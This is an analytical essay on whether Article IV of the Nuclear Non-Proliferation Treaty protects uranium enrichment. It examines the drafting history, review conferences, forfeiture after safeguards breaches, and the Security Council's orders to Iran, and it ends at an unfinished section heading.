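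Sokolski does not press the point that far. In his June 2026 commentary, *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong*, he proposes that NPT members should "henceforth" help no additional non-weapon states to enrich or reprocess. This new rule for newcomers would be hard to derive from Article IV, which protects all parties without discrimination.

### What counts as manufacture

Article IV requires peaceful nuclear work to conform with Article II, which forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to "manufacture" nuclear weapons. The treaty does not define "manufacture," and the word's meaning determines how close to a bomb a state can get under Article IV. If it means only assembling the weapon, a state could lawfully make every part without putting them together. If it includes making the explosive material, nearly all enrichment becomes suspect.

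In Geneva in February 1966, Alva Myrdal of Sweden compared the path to a weapon to "a long ladder with many rungs" and asked which rung the ban should apply to, since banning only the last step seemed late. A month later Burma's delegate answered that a promise not to manufacture weapons would "in effect mean forgoing the production of fissionable material". Michael Wright of Britain had said in 1962 that controls should concentrate on that material, because every nuclear weapon contains it and no other weapon does.

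In his 2026 commentary, Sokolski says that the Swedish, British and Burmese delegates explained why the conference rejected proposals in 1967 to guarantee access to the whole fuel cycle. If he means the statements that Zarate quotes, the dates do not fit. Wright spoke three years before either superpower had published a draft of the NPT, and the other two spoke more than a year before the 1967 proposals. Sokolski and Squassoni, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 2025, add that the delegates who raised the danger were assured that the treaty would deal with it later, and that it never did. This weakens the narrow reading, because several governments warned that making fuel brought a state close to a bomb and then accepted a treaty that did not ban it.

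American officials settled on a test of purpose, which William Foster described to the Senate in the same 1968 testimony in which he said the treaty allowed safeguarded enrichment. *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), by the physicist James Acton in Arms Control Wonk, reconstructs the test. Facts suggesting that a state was doing something in order to get a nuclear explosive would be evidence of a breach. A prototype bomb would count as manufacture, and so would components useful only in a bomb. Enriched uranium is not in that class, because reactors use it as fuel. Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle the matter. Foster also told the senators that the treaty permitted plutonium-fuelled reactors, and even research on metallic plutonium, as long as they were under safeguards.

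Acton cites the arms-control scholar Josef Goldblat, who found that nobody had challenged Foster's criteria. But Acton warns that one paragraph of Senate testimony does not decide what a treaty means. Goodman gives the testimony more weight, noting that the United States also told other governments during the negotiations that the treaty did not prohibit safeguarded enrichment. He regards American statements as authoritative because the United States wrote the text with the Soviet Union. That may give them too much weight, since 189 other parties did not write the treaty, but those parties received the American assurances before they joined, or could have read them.

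Under Foster's test, identical plants can be lawful in one country and part of a weapons programme in another. Ford's 2005 speech lists warning signs: undeclared facilities, front companies, security beyond what a civil plant needs, systematic deception of inspectors, and a programme that makes more sense for weapons than for power. Acton considers peaceful intent impossible to determine in practice, which is the test's main weakness.

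The lawyer Eldon Greenberg, whose memorandum Zarate draws on, offered a partial remedy. He argued that if an activity carries great risks, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be safeguarded with certainty, others should presume that its purpose is to make a weapon. As a rule of evidence, this fits well with Foster's test, and a state could rebut the presumption by explaining the activity. Zarate treats much the same factors as limits on the right itself, so an uneconomic plant would lose its protection even if its owner had no intention of making weapons.

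Iran has enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors need, which is evidence of a weapons purpose. But Pandey describes the enrichment as a protest and a negotiating tactic after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. If she is right, Iran was not manufacturing a weapon in Foster's sense, but it is hard to call bargaining leverage a peaceful use of nuclear energy. Some enrichment may thus be neither forbidden by Article II nor protected by Article IV.

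### The states that enrich

A few of the NPT's 186 non-nuclear-weapon states have made their own nuclear fuel. Sokolski lists Japan, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, the Netherlands and Germany as states that the United States and others allowed to do so. West Germany and the Netherlands ratified the treaty in 1975, five years after they formed a centrifuge partnership with Britain. Argentina and Brazil developed enrichment before they joined in the 1990s and did not renounce it when they joined. South Africa made bomb material before it joined in 1991 and no longer enriches uranium.

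Sokolski and Squassoni see this history as a series of American mistakes, in which Washington handed out "nuclear hall-passes" one country at a time. That description fits some cases, such as the American authorization in the early 1980s for Japan to separate plutonium. The spent fuel was of American origin, so Washington was consenting as a supplier. But the United States did not supply the centrifuges that the Dutch, Germans and Brazilians developed, so its acceptance of those plants is better evidence that governments did not think the NPT forbade them.

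Most members have never enriched uranium. Ford told the 2005 conference that more than 170 parties had already decided that these technologies were costly and unnecessary. But a state that does without an enrichment plant because buying fuel is cheaper has not taken a position on whether it has the right to build one.

Governments' responses when asked to give up the option are more telling. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to states that already had full-scale, working plants, and guarantee fuel to states that renounced such plants. According to Sokolski, Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina were among those unwilling to give up their "right". Most of these had no dispute with Washington. Bush also described the problem as a "loophole" in the treaty, and Ford told the 2005 conference that sound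 policy could close it. Calling it a loophole implies that the treaty did not already forbid such plants.

Sokolski and Squassoni acknowledge that both the Bush and Obama administrations accepted that a right to make fuel existed, though they think both were wrong. In 2010 Sokolski wrote that most foreign ministries, including those of the United States and Iran, held much the same view of Article IV. American statements have since become harder to reconcile. On 29 April 2026, Sokolski reports, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary", and on 12 May President Trump said that Iran could enrich after a moratorium.

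### What the review conferences agreed

The parties have come closest to a joint statement on the fuel cycle at their review conferences. Iran's working paper cites the final documents of 1985, 2000 and 2010, which all state that each country's choices and decisions on peaceful uses should be respected "without jeopardizing its policies or international cooperation agreements" and "its fuel-cycle policies". The parties adopted these documents by consensus, so the United States accepted this wording each time. The three conferences since then, most recently in 2026, have all failed to agree on a final document, as Flatoff and Kimball note.

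Iran reads the sentence as confirming that the right includes enrichment. The sentence does show that the parties considered fuel-cycle policy a national decision, which is hard to reconcile with an unwritten ban on making fuel. But it does not mention enrichment or state a right, and "should be respected" is advisory. "Each country" also includes suppliers, so a government whose policy is never to export centrifuges can ask for the same respect for its choice.

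The documents also give the other side some support. Zarate points out that the 2000 conference described the right as one that parties exercise in conformity with "articles I, II and III", which adds safeguards to the condition in Article IV. The Non-Aligned Movement used the same formula at its 2006 summit. This wording supports Goodman's insistence on inspection, but it gives little support to Zarate's further claim that some activities are beyond inspection altogether, because neither text contains that claim.

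### What the parties really disagree about

Much of the quarrel becomes clearer when one separates three questions that the word "right" runs together.

| | May a state in good standing enrich under safeguards? | Must others refrain from hindering it? | Must others supply the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goodman | Yes, if not for weapons | No | No |
| Zarate | Only if economic, low-risk and effectively safeguardable | No | No, but they must make the benefits available |

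The first question is about a liberty, and the other two are about claim-rights. Iran's arguments are good on the first and much weaker on the others. Its working paper asks for "full access" to nuclear materials, technology and equipment, and for an end to restrictions on any state with a full safeguards agreement in force. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), calls any measure that hampers the fullest exercise of the right a material breach of the treaty. On that reading, Japan would breach the NPT by refusing an export licence. Article IV does not go that far, and the drafters rejected proposals that would have come closer.

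Sokolski, on the other side, also misreads those rejected proposals when he treats them as proof that no right to make fuel exists. Spain wanted the exchange of information to cover fuel technology, and Mexico wanted a duty to promote peaceful uses. Both proposals concerned what other states would have to share, so rejecting them did not ban a state from making its own fuel.

American officials have usually been careful about this distinction. The 2005 speech denied any right "to receive" a particular technology from other states but left open whether a state could develop one by itself. Sokolski told a congressional hearing the next year that Ford had probably also wanted to deny that states had a right as such to develop enrichment on their own, but that he did not get approval. The US government chose not to make that argument, although it was then pressing Iran hard over enrichment.

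The evidence favours Goodman's reading, most strongly on supply, where the text, the drafting record and decades of export controls all support it. The evidence is also fairly strong on the liberty to enrich for peaceful purposes under safeguards, given Foster's testimony, the plants that other governments accepted and the review-conference language. Non-interference is less settled. The treaty creates no general duty to leave another state's fuel cycle alone, but a party that agreed three times to respect other states' fuel-cycle choices owes some explanation when it tries to prevent one.

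The United States therefore cannot easily tell a country with a clean record that the NPT already forbids it to enrich. It has to offer something in return for a promise not to enrich, as it did when the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 cooperation agreement. The case against Iran's centrifuges rests mostly on its record of violations.

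## Does a state lose the right if it breaks its safeguards agreement?

Article IV requires peaceful nuclear work to conform with Articles I and II but does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards. If the right depends only on Articles I and II, a state that hides nuclear material from inspectors without trying to make a weapon has broken an obligation but kept its right. If the right also depends on Article III, the same state may have lost the treaty's protection for its whole programme. The United States has long argued for something like the second view, mainly against Iran, which the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found in non-compliance in 2005.

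### What the review conferences added

In May 1995 the parties extended the NPT indefinitely and, in the same package, adopted a set of principles without a vote. The paragraph on peaceful uses, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1996), calls for states to exercise the right "in conformity with articles I, II as well as III of the Treaty". The delegates knew that the treaty's own wording mentions only Articles I and II. Earlier that month, the committee reviewing peaceful uses had an agenda that kept the treaty's condition and listed Article III separately, as a provision to review alongside Article IV (FAS, *Report of Main Committee III*, 1995).

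The 2000 conference kept the addition. The 2010 record is less clear. A passage in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2010) makes the right conditional on "articles I, II, III and IV", but it is part of a review of the treaty for which the conference president alone took responsibility. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026) shows that the conference only took note of that review. The conference did adopt the action plan that followed, which asks parties to conform to "all the provisions of the Treaty" on peaceful uses and applies those four articles to transfers of technology.

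A review conference cannot amend the NPT, but the parties' later agreements count when lawyers interpret it. These agreements are fairly good evidence that governments expect a state to comply with its safeguards while it uses nuclear energy. None of them covers what happens to the right if the state does not comply.

The phrase "in conformity with" in Article IV could apply to an activity or to a state. If it applies to an activity, a secret enrichment plant is not protected, but the same state's declared power reactors are. If it applies to a state, running a secret plant removes protection from all of that state's nuclear activities. Driving licences work in the first way, because a driver who speeds keeps the licence until an authority takes it away. The NPT creates no authority with the power to take away a state's right.

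### The case for forfeiture

In a statement for the United States to the 2005 review conference, Ford made two claims of different strength. The first is that Article IV does not protect a violator from the consequences of its breach, including measures that other states take against its nuclear programme. This is hard to dispute, because the article is only a savings clause. Goodman points out that the UN and the IAEA are older than the treaty, and that the treaty did not affect their power to impose sanctions.

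The second claim is that a state in breach of any of the treaty's first three articles should get none of the benefits of Article IV from other states or the IAEA. Ford also wanted suppliers to try to stop a state from using equipment it had obtained in connection with a material violation, and to have the equipment destroyed or returned. He based the condition on what states had accepted when they joined, but much of his argument depends on the words "as well as with Article III", which he added in brackets after quoting the treaty's reference to Articles I and II.

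Article II is a better basis for the same conclusion. Sokolski argues that conformity with Articles I and II implies conformity with Article III, because a non-nuclear-weapon state that refused safeguards would implicitly violate its promise not to make weapons. That argument works for outright refusal, but a state that accepts inspectors and leaves an experiment out of its reports is a different case. Ford's list of warning signs covers this case by treating a pattern of safeguards violations as evidence of a breach of Article II if the pattern suggests intent rather than mistake. Goodman reasons similarly. Others presume that work under safeguards is peaceful, and a state that diverts material or works in secret can no longer rely on that presumption.

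On this version, the state loses its protection because it was probably seeking a weapon, and Article IV's wording supports that. In a 2011 debate with Daniel Joyner, which Carnegie (2011) summarises, Ford argued that states had waived any ability to claim the right while violating Articles I and II.

There is also a practical argument for restricting the right after a breach. Suppose a state secretly builds an enrichment plant, gets caught, declares the plant and continues its work. If its right is unaffected, it has lost nothing by hiding the plant and has gained several years of work without inspection. Other states would then have reason to do the same.

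### The case against

Joyner replies to the American argument in an extract from his 2011 book. Arms Control Law published the extract in 2013 as *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (A CSA is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material.) As Joyner describes it, the argument is that breaking a safeguards agreement cancels a state's Article IV rights because it breaches Article III, and a breach of Article III cancels those rights. He rejects both premises.

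He rejects the second premise, arguing that the right exists independently of the treaty and that nothing in the NPT makes it depend on Article III. At the Carnegie debate he linked this to the Lotus principle, from a 1927 judgment, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Ford answered that the principle does not help a state that has agreed to a condition. That is true of Articles I and II, but it does not settle whether the right also depends on Article III.

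Joyner's objection to the first premise is more surprising. He holds that Article III only obliges a state to conclude a safeguards agreement. In his view, the duty to obey the agreement comes from the general rule that states must keep their treaties, and reading that duty into Article III as well would make the article redundant. This is ingenious but not very convincing. Under Article III each non-nuclear-weapon state "undertakes to accept safeguards", and a government that signs an agreement and then hides a plant from the inspectors has hardly accepted them. Treaties also often repeat existing duties, so redundancy is weak evidence against reading the duty into Article III.

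His argument about what a finding of non-compliance proves is stronger. A finding can rest on technical lapses in accounting. Under the standard agreement, the Board may also report to the Security Council merely because inspectors cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, notes that neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements use the term "non-compliance", and that member states have never agreed on a definition. The IAEA's secretariat makes the technical assessment and the Board then decides, in a process that can be political. Alvira writes that a finding does not show that a state has a secret weapons programme, but is a serious sign that the state has failed in its obligations.

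States and scholars disagree about who may decide that a state has breached the treaty. At a 2009 meeting Iran said that no party should have its rights limited "based on allegations of non-compliance", according to Ford's chapter in Sokolski's collection. That objection is fair against a unilateral accusation from Washington but weaker once the Board has made a finding. Joyner goes further and argues that only an international court may decide, because the Board has a technical role and the IAEA is a party to every safeguards agreement. As he acknowledges, however, the NPT does not give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes under it. If only a court could establish a breach, a state could usually avoid a ruling by refusing to go before one. Under international law, states generally judge one another's breaches themselves and bear responsibility if they judge wrongly.

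### Three ways to suspend something

Although the NPT has no forfeiture clause, other states have two remedies under international law and a third under the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute.

| Route | Who may use it | What they may suspend | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material breach (Vienna Convention, Article 60) | All the other parties unanimously, a party specially affected, or any party if the breach radically changes everyone's position | The NPT's operation, in whole or in part | The states that suspended the treaty resume it |
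| Countermeasures (customary law) | A state injured by the breach | An obligation it owes the violator, in proportion to the injury | The violator complies again |
| IAEA Statute, Article XII.C | The Board; for membership rights, the General Conference by a two-thirds vote | Technical assistance, supplied materials, rights of membership | The state takes corrective action and the agency lifts the measure |

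Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as the repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the convention, but in 1971 the International Court of Justice treated Article 60 as largely a statement of customary law. A hidden enrichment programme could well qualify, though a few missing entries in a laboratory's accounts would not. The other 190 parties would not all agree in a contested case, so in practice a state responding to the breach would have to show that it was specially affected or that the breach changed the position of every party. Arms-control treaties are the usual example of a breach affecting every party, because each state's restraint depends on the others'.

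Joyner accepts that many parties might use Article 60 against a proven violator, and thinks this would in practice nullify the NPT's terms for that state. But while a supplier that suspended the treaty would free itself from its own duties, above all the duty in Article IV, paragraph 2, to facilitate nuclear exchange, the violator would still be free to enrich, because that freedom does not come from the NPT. Suspending the whole treaty would also release the violator from its promise to that supplier not to make weapons, so a careful government would suspend only the part about cooperation.

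Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state comply with its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate. It may not use force, and it should choose measures it can reverse. These rules could excuse a supplier for breaking a nuclear cooperation agreement or a trade commitment. A countermeasure does not impose a new duty on the target, whose original obligation to accept safeguards remains in force.

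Under Article XII.C, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to put matters right "forthwith" and must inform all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can impose penalties if the state then fails to take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time". In June 1994 the Board suspended its non-medical assistance to North Korea, which then left the agency. The Board had no power to close a reactor that North Korea had built itself.

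All three routes therefore affect what others owe or give the violator, which is the claim-right side of Article IV, but do not remove its liberty to enrich. Other governments can impose a duty to stop enriching only with the state's consent or through a binding decision of the Security Council.

### South Korea, Egypt and Libya

If breaking a safeguards agreement forfeited the right, Iran would not be the only state to have lost it. In *IAEA Legal Standards* (Ford 2012), a published exchange between the two lawyers and the verification specialist Andreas Persbo, Joyner cites Pierre Goldschmidt, a former IAEA deputy director general. Goldschmidt counted four states whose safeguards failures the director general had reported to the Board since 2003: Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt. He found the Board's responses inconsistent.

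In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government laboratory had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It had recently accepted an additional protocol, an optional agreement that requires a state to disclose more and gives inspectors wider access. The scientists had produced only about 200 milligrams, at an average of roughly 10 per cent uranium-235, but the most enriched part had reached 77 per cent. Inspectors also looked into an experiment in the early 1980s in which researchers had separated less than a gram of plutonium. South Korea had not reported either experiment at the time. The enrichment was also hard to reconcile with its 1992 declaration with North Korea, in which both promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing facilities.

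In November 2004 the Board's chairman called South Korea's failures a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small, that the country had cooperated and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. The Board made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not report the matter to the Security Council. Six months later, Ford told the 2005 conference that states not in compliance with Article III should lose their benefits. He named Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as states that had sought fuel-making technology for weapons, and did not mention South Korea. No supplier cut South Korea off, and it went on to export power reactors. In November 2025 the White House backed a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there.

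Egypt's lapses were more mundane. In February 2005 the director general reported that Egypt had failed to declare some uranium and thorium, along with experiments in which scientists had irradiated small amounts of them in research reactors. He called this a matter of concern but found that the inspectors' findings were consistent with Egypt's explanation. The Board discussed the report the next month and adopted no resolution. Egypt could still buy nuclear technology, and Russia began building a large power plant there in 2022. Egypt has still not accepted an additional protocol, so inspectors are less able to rule out hidden work there than in South Korea.

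Libya is a much harder test. In December 2003 it admitted to a secret weapons programme. Over about two decades it had imported uranium without reporting it and bought centrifuges and weapon design documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. This went far beyond faulty accounts, and seeking help with a bomb design is hard to reconcile with Article II. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance under Article XII.C and reported it to the Security Council, but for information only, and praised its cooperation. Joyner's remark in the 2012 exchange that the Board referred only Iran is therefore slightly wrong, though Iran was the only one of the four whose report led to sanctions.

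Libya, the state with the clearest breach of Article II, did not permanently lose its peaceful nuclear programme. It gave up its centrifuges and weapon documents under an arrangement with the United States and Britain but kept its research reactor at Tajura. France signed a memorandum with Libya on civil nuclear cooperation in 2007, and by 2008 the IAEA was treating safeguards there as routine.

Defenders of forfeiture can answer that all three governments cooperated once the facts came out, and that South Korea's and Egypt's breaches were minor. Those are sensible reasons to treat violators differently, but relying on them gives up the idea that the breach itself ends the right. The outcome seems to have depended on whether the state corrected the breach and whether others still suspected a weapons purpose. Politics also played a part, since South Korea was an American ally and Washington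 wanted Libya to be an example of the benefits of disarming.

### Proving that a breach is over

Under Article XII.C a state recovers its position by taking corrective action, and Alvira puts the burden on the state to restore confidence by engaging openly with inspectors. The NPT does not specify how much openness is enough. In the 2012 exchange Joyner argued that Iran had already corrected its old breach, because the IAEA was by then applying safeguards to every facility and activity that the Board had cited, and the director general kept confirming that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

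Persbo replied that the agency had confirmed only that declared material was where Iran said it was, not that Iran had declared everything. Ford cited Iran's safeguards agreement, which covers "all" nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. He said that on Joyner's reading Iran would never have been in non-compliance, even while it was secretly converting uranium and separating plutonium. The wording of the agreement favours Ford and Persbo, and it would be odd if a state caught hiding material could clear itself by accounting only for what it had since chosen to declare.

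Their standard is hard to apply, however, because inspectors usually need an additional protocol before they can conclude that a state has no undeclared material, and the 2010 conference recorded that accepting one is a sovereign decision. Persbo himself noted that the IAEA could not draw that conclusion for more than 50 other countries, and nobody suggests that they have lost the right. A stricter test for a state with a record of concealment is easy to defend, but it needs a legal basis beyond the ordinary safeguards agreement. According to New Paradigms Forum's *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT*, Goldschmidt proposed creating that basis in advance through a standing Security Council resolution, which would give the IAEA wider powers of inspection in any state found in non-compliance. The same rule would then apply to allies and adversaries.

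## Could the Security Council order Iran to stop enriching?

Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium in 2003 at the request of three European governments, but withdrew its agreement in 2005. The UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop in 2006. Iran denies that the Council had the power to do so and never obeyed the order.

### The safeguards case

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The secrecy alone did not clearly break Iran's safeguards agreement. Under its arrangements with the IAEA at the time, Iran had to give the agency design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it, and Natanz did not yet hold any. But inspectors did find breaches during 2003. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium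 in 1991 without reporting it, used uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran to test centrifuges it had been working on since 1985, enriched small amounts of uranium with lasers and separated a little plutonium.

In November 2003 the IAEA reported that it had so far found no evidence linking this undeclared work to a weapons programme. It added that, given Iran's past concealment, it would need time to conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful. Iran's ambassador to the UN, Javad Zarif, quoted the finding of no evidence to the Security Council in 2006, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006). Goodman notes that the United States concluded that Iran had intended to make nuclear weapons.

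Meanwhile Iran negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In November 2003 it agreed to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and in December it signed an additional protocol. Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, calls the suspension a "voluntary, unilateral measure" and says that Iran broke its terms intermittently until the two sides made a more specific agreement in November 2004. In that agreement the Europeans accepted that the suspension was not a legal obligation. In August 2005 they offered Iran incentives and asked for a binding commitment not to pursue fuel-cycle work. Iran refused, and on 10 August it removed the IAEA's seals from its uranium conversion plant at Esfahan.

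On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance. The Board usually decides by consensus, but this time 22 members voted in favour, Venezuela voted against and 12 abstained, including Russia and China. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council and listed the steps it considered necessary, including a full suspension. *The Security Council and Iran* (Spies, 2007) points out that the Board's text also describes such steps as voluntary and not legally binding. Reed agrees with Iran up to this point, because neither the NPT nor the IAEA's Statute lets the agency make a state suspend fuel-cycle work.

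### The Council's orders

| Resolution | Vote | Charter article | What the Council required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1 (Qatar against) | 40 | Iran to suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing work, including research, within a month |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0 | 41 | The same suspension, extended to heavy-water projects; all states to stop supplying related technology and to freeze listed assets |
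| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0 | 41 | The same suspension; a ban on Iranian arms exports; more names on the asset list |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0, Indonesia abstaining | 41 | The same suspension; a travel ban on some officials; wider trade restrictions |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2, Lebanon abstaining | 41 | The same suspension; no new enrichment plants; no work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons; no sales of heavy weapons to Iran |

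The Council still allowed nuclear power in Iran. Resolution 1737, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), exempted equipment and finished fuel for light-water reactors, the type Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr. It also let the IAEA help Iran with medicine, farming and safety.

The five permanent members and Germany kept an offer open alongside the sanctions. In June 2006 they had proposed to help Iran build reactors, give it a share in an enrichment plant in Russia, and set aside a reserve of up to five years' fuel. They also offered to reaffirm Iran's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The Council attached the proposal to resolution 1747. The Arms Control Association describes the 2008 resolution as part of the same "dual track approach".

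By 2010 Iran had begun enriching to 20 per cent and had disclosed a second enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow. Brazil and Turkey nonetheless voted against resolution 1929. Three weeks earlier they had persuaded Iran to agree to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad in return for research-reactor fuel. Their joint declaration with Iran explicitly included enrichment in the right to peaceful nuclear energy, something the Council never did.

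### How an order turns a liberty into a duty

The NPT leaves states free to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, but another rule can still impose a duty not to. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A Council decision that Iran shall suspend enrichment therefore creates such a duty without changing the NPT. Article IV is no defence because it is only a savings clause.

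Chapter VII of the Charter contains the Council's powers of coercion. Article 39 gives the Council the task of determining whether a threat to the peace exists. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse. Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as a trade ban, to enforce its decisions.

Reed also relies on Article 103 of the Charter, which gives a member's Charter obligations priority over its obligations under any other agreement. She concludes that the Council's order supersedes what the NPT offers. Her conclusion is probably right, but Article 103 isn't the best support for it. The article deals with conflicts between obligations, and the NPT does not oblige Iran to enrich. Iran could have complied with both the NPT and the Council by leaving its centrifuges idle. Article 103 does apply to suppliers, because Article IV of the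 NPT obliges them to facilitate nuclear exchange, while resolution 1737 obliged them to withhold some of it from Iran. Their obligation under the resolution therefore prevailed.

Resolution 1696 raised a further doubt because the Council "demands" a suspension, whereas Article 25 covers "decisions". The International Court of Justice said in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that whether a resolution binds depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions invoked. The Council stated in resolution 1696 that it was acting under Article 40 "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". Russia and France both told the meeting that the suspension was now mandatory, and China reminded Iran of Article 25. These statements are strong evidence that the demand was binding, and from December 2006 the Council removed any doubt by using the word "decides".

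### What the Council had done to Iraq

In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor, the Council unanimously recognised Iraq's "inalienable sovereign right" to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In 1991 it barred Iraq from exercising most of that right.

On 3 April 1991, after a coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 687 under Chapter VII. It required Iraq to agree unconditionally not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, material usable in them, or any facilities for producing either. Inspectors then uncovered a secret enrichment programme. In August 1991, in resolution 707, the Council demanded that Iraq halt all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry. The halt was to last until the Council and the IAEA were satisfied that Iraq had complied. Iraq remained a party to the NPT, so Article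 IV still applied to it. The Council lifted these restrictions only in December 2010, although inspectors had dismantled the weapons programme in the 1990s.

Iran can point to real differences between its case and Iraq's. Iraq had invaded a neighbour, and the Council had declared a breach of the peace on the day of the invasion. Iraq had also accepted resolution 687, under protest, as a condition of the ceasefire. But its acceptance does not explain the general halt, which the Council imposed unanimously and which went beyond the resolution. The Iraqi case is good authority that the Council can stop an NPT party's peaceful nuclear work, but much weaker authority that it can do so without first finding a threat to the peace.

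### The missing finding

In July 2006 Zarif told the Council that Iran's programme threatened nobody and that the Council had no legal basis for dealing with it. In March 2007 Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said the programme fell "outside the Council's Charter-based mandate", quoted in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007).

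Reed answers that the Charter leaves the Council to determine what threatens the peace, and that the Council did so by adopting resolution 1696. She is right about the Charter, but the text of the resolution does not support her second claim. The Council did not state in any of the five resolutions that Iran's programme was a threat to the peace. It described itself only as "concerned by the proliferation risks" and "mindful of its primary responsibility" for peace. The omission looks deliberate, because in October 2006, two months before it imposed sanctions on Iran, the Council had responded to North Korea's nuclear test by finding "a clear threat to international peace and security".

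Spies, who worked for the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, regards the finding as a legal condition for sanctions. He suggests the Council left it out so that the United States could not treat the resolutions as permission to use force, as some governments feared after the invasion of Iraq. The Council's debates fit this explanation. Tanzania said it had voted for resolution 1696 essentially because the text ruled out force, a point Russia also stressed. In March 2007 South Africa's ambassador asked why the Council was treating Iran as a threat without saying so, and then voted for the resolution.

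The objection is weaker against resolution 1696, adopted under Article 40, than against the four resolutions under Article 41, because the Council can use Article 40 before it decides on the measures in Article 39. Supporters of those four can cite resolution 1540 of 2004, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), in which the Council declared that the proliferation of nuclear weapons is a threat to peace. This supports their case only if Iran's programme amounted to proliferation, which Iran denied. In resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council said that it "will determine if" a case of non-compliance is a threat, so it evidently did not regard every breach as one.

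The omission weakens the legal basis of the Iran resolutions but probably does not invalidate them. The court's Namibia opinion held that a resolution passed under the Council's rules of procedure must be presumed valid, and that Article 25 is not limited to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. By invoking Article 41, the Council implied that it considered the article's conditions met. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, who hold well over half the votes in the General Assembly, could have sought the court's opinion on the resolutions but never did.

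### A treaty right against a resolution

Zarif also argued that the Council could not take away a right recognised in a treaty. In December 2006 he said that states should not arbitrarily reinterpret treaties, even through resolutions. But the Council did not reinterpret the NPT. In resolutions 1696, 1737 and 1747 it recalled the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the words of Article IV, leaving out only "inalienable", and then ordered Iran to suspend one way of exercising it. Members saw no contradiction between recognising the right and ordering the suspension. Qatar said that "nobody could deny" the right, according to the United Nations' *Statements by National Governments* (2007), and voted for resolution 1747 the same day.

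When the Council wanted to protect treaty rights in resolution 1540, it did so explicitly, deciding that none of the new obligations should alter the rights of NPT parties. The Iran resolutions contain no such clause.

The closest court ruling concerns Libya. After the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, Libya argued that the Montreal Convention, a treaty on aviation security, allowed it to try the two suspects itself. The Council ordered Libya to comply with American and British requests to surrender them. In April 1992 the International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya's claimed treaty rights because the Council's order appeared to prevail under Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter. The ruling was provisional, the parties ended the case before a final judgment, and the Council had expressly found a threat to the peace, but the ruling still strongly favours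 the Council on the question of treaty rights.

To escape this reasoning, Iran would have to show that the right is one of the few peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, that no agreement can override. Judge Elihu Lauterpacht argued in a 1993 opinion that the Council cannot override such a norm either. But states cannot contract out of a peremptory norm, and the United Arab Emirates has agreed not to enrich. Calling the right "inalienable" does not make it a peremptory norm.

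Iran had a better argument that the suspension might become permanent. Under Article 40, provisional measures do not prejudice the rights or claims of the parties, and Russia described the suspension as an interim measure. Yet the Council would lift the sanctions permanently only after it determined that Iran had complied fully, so, as Spies notes, any permanent member could veto lifting them. The June 2006 offer allowed for a review of the moratorium only once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activities, and the IAEA could not yet confirm this for dozens of other countries either.

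### A political referral

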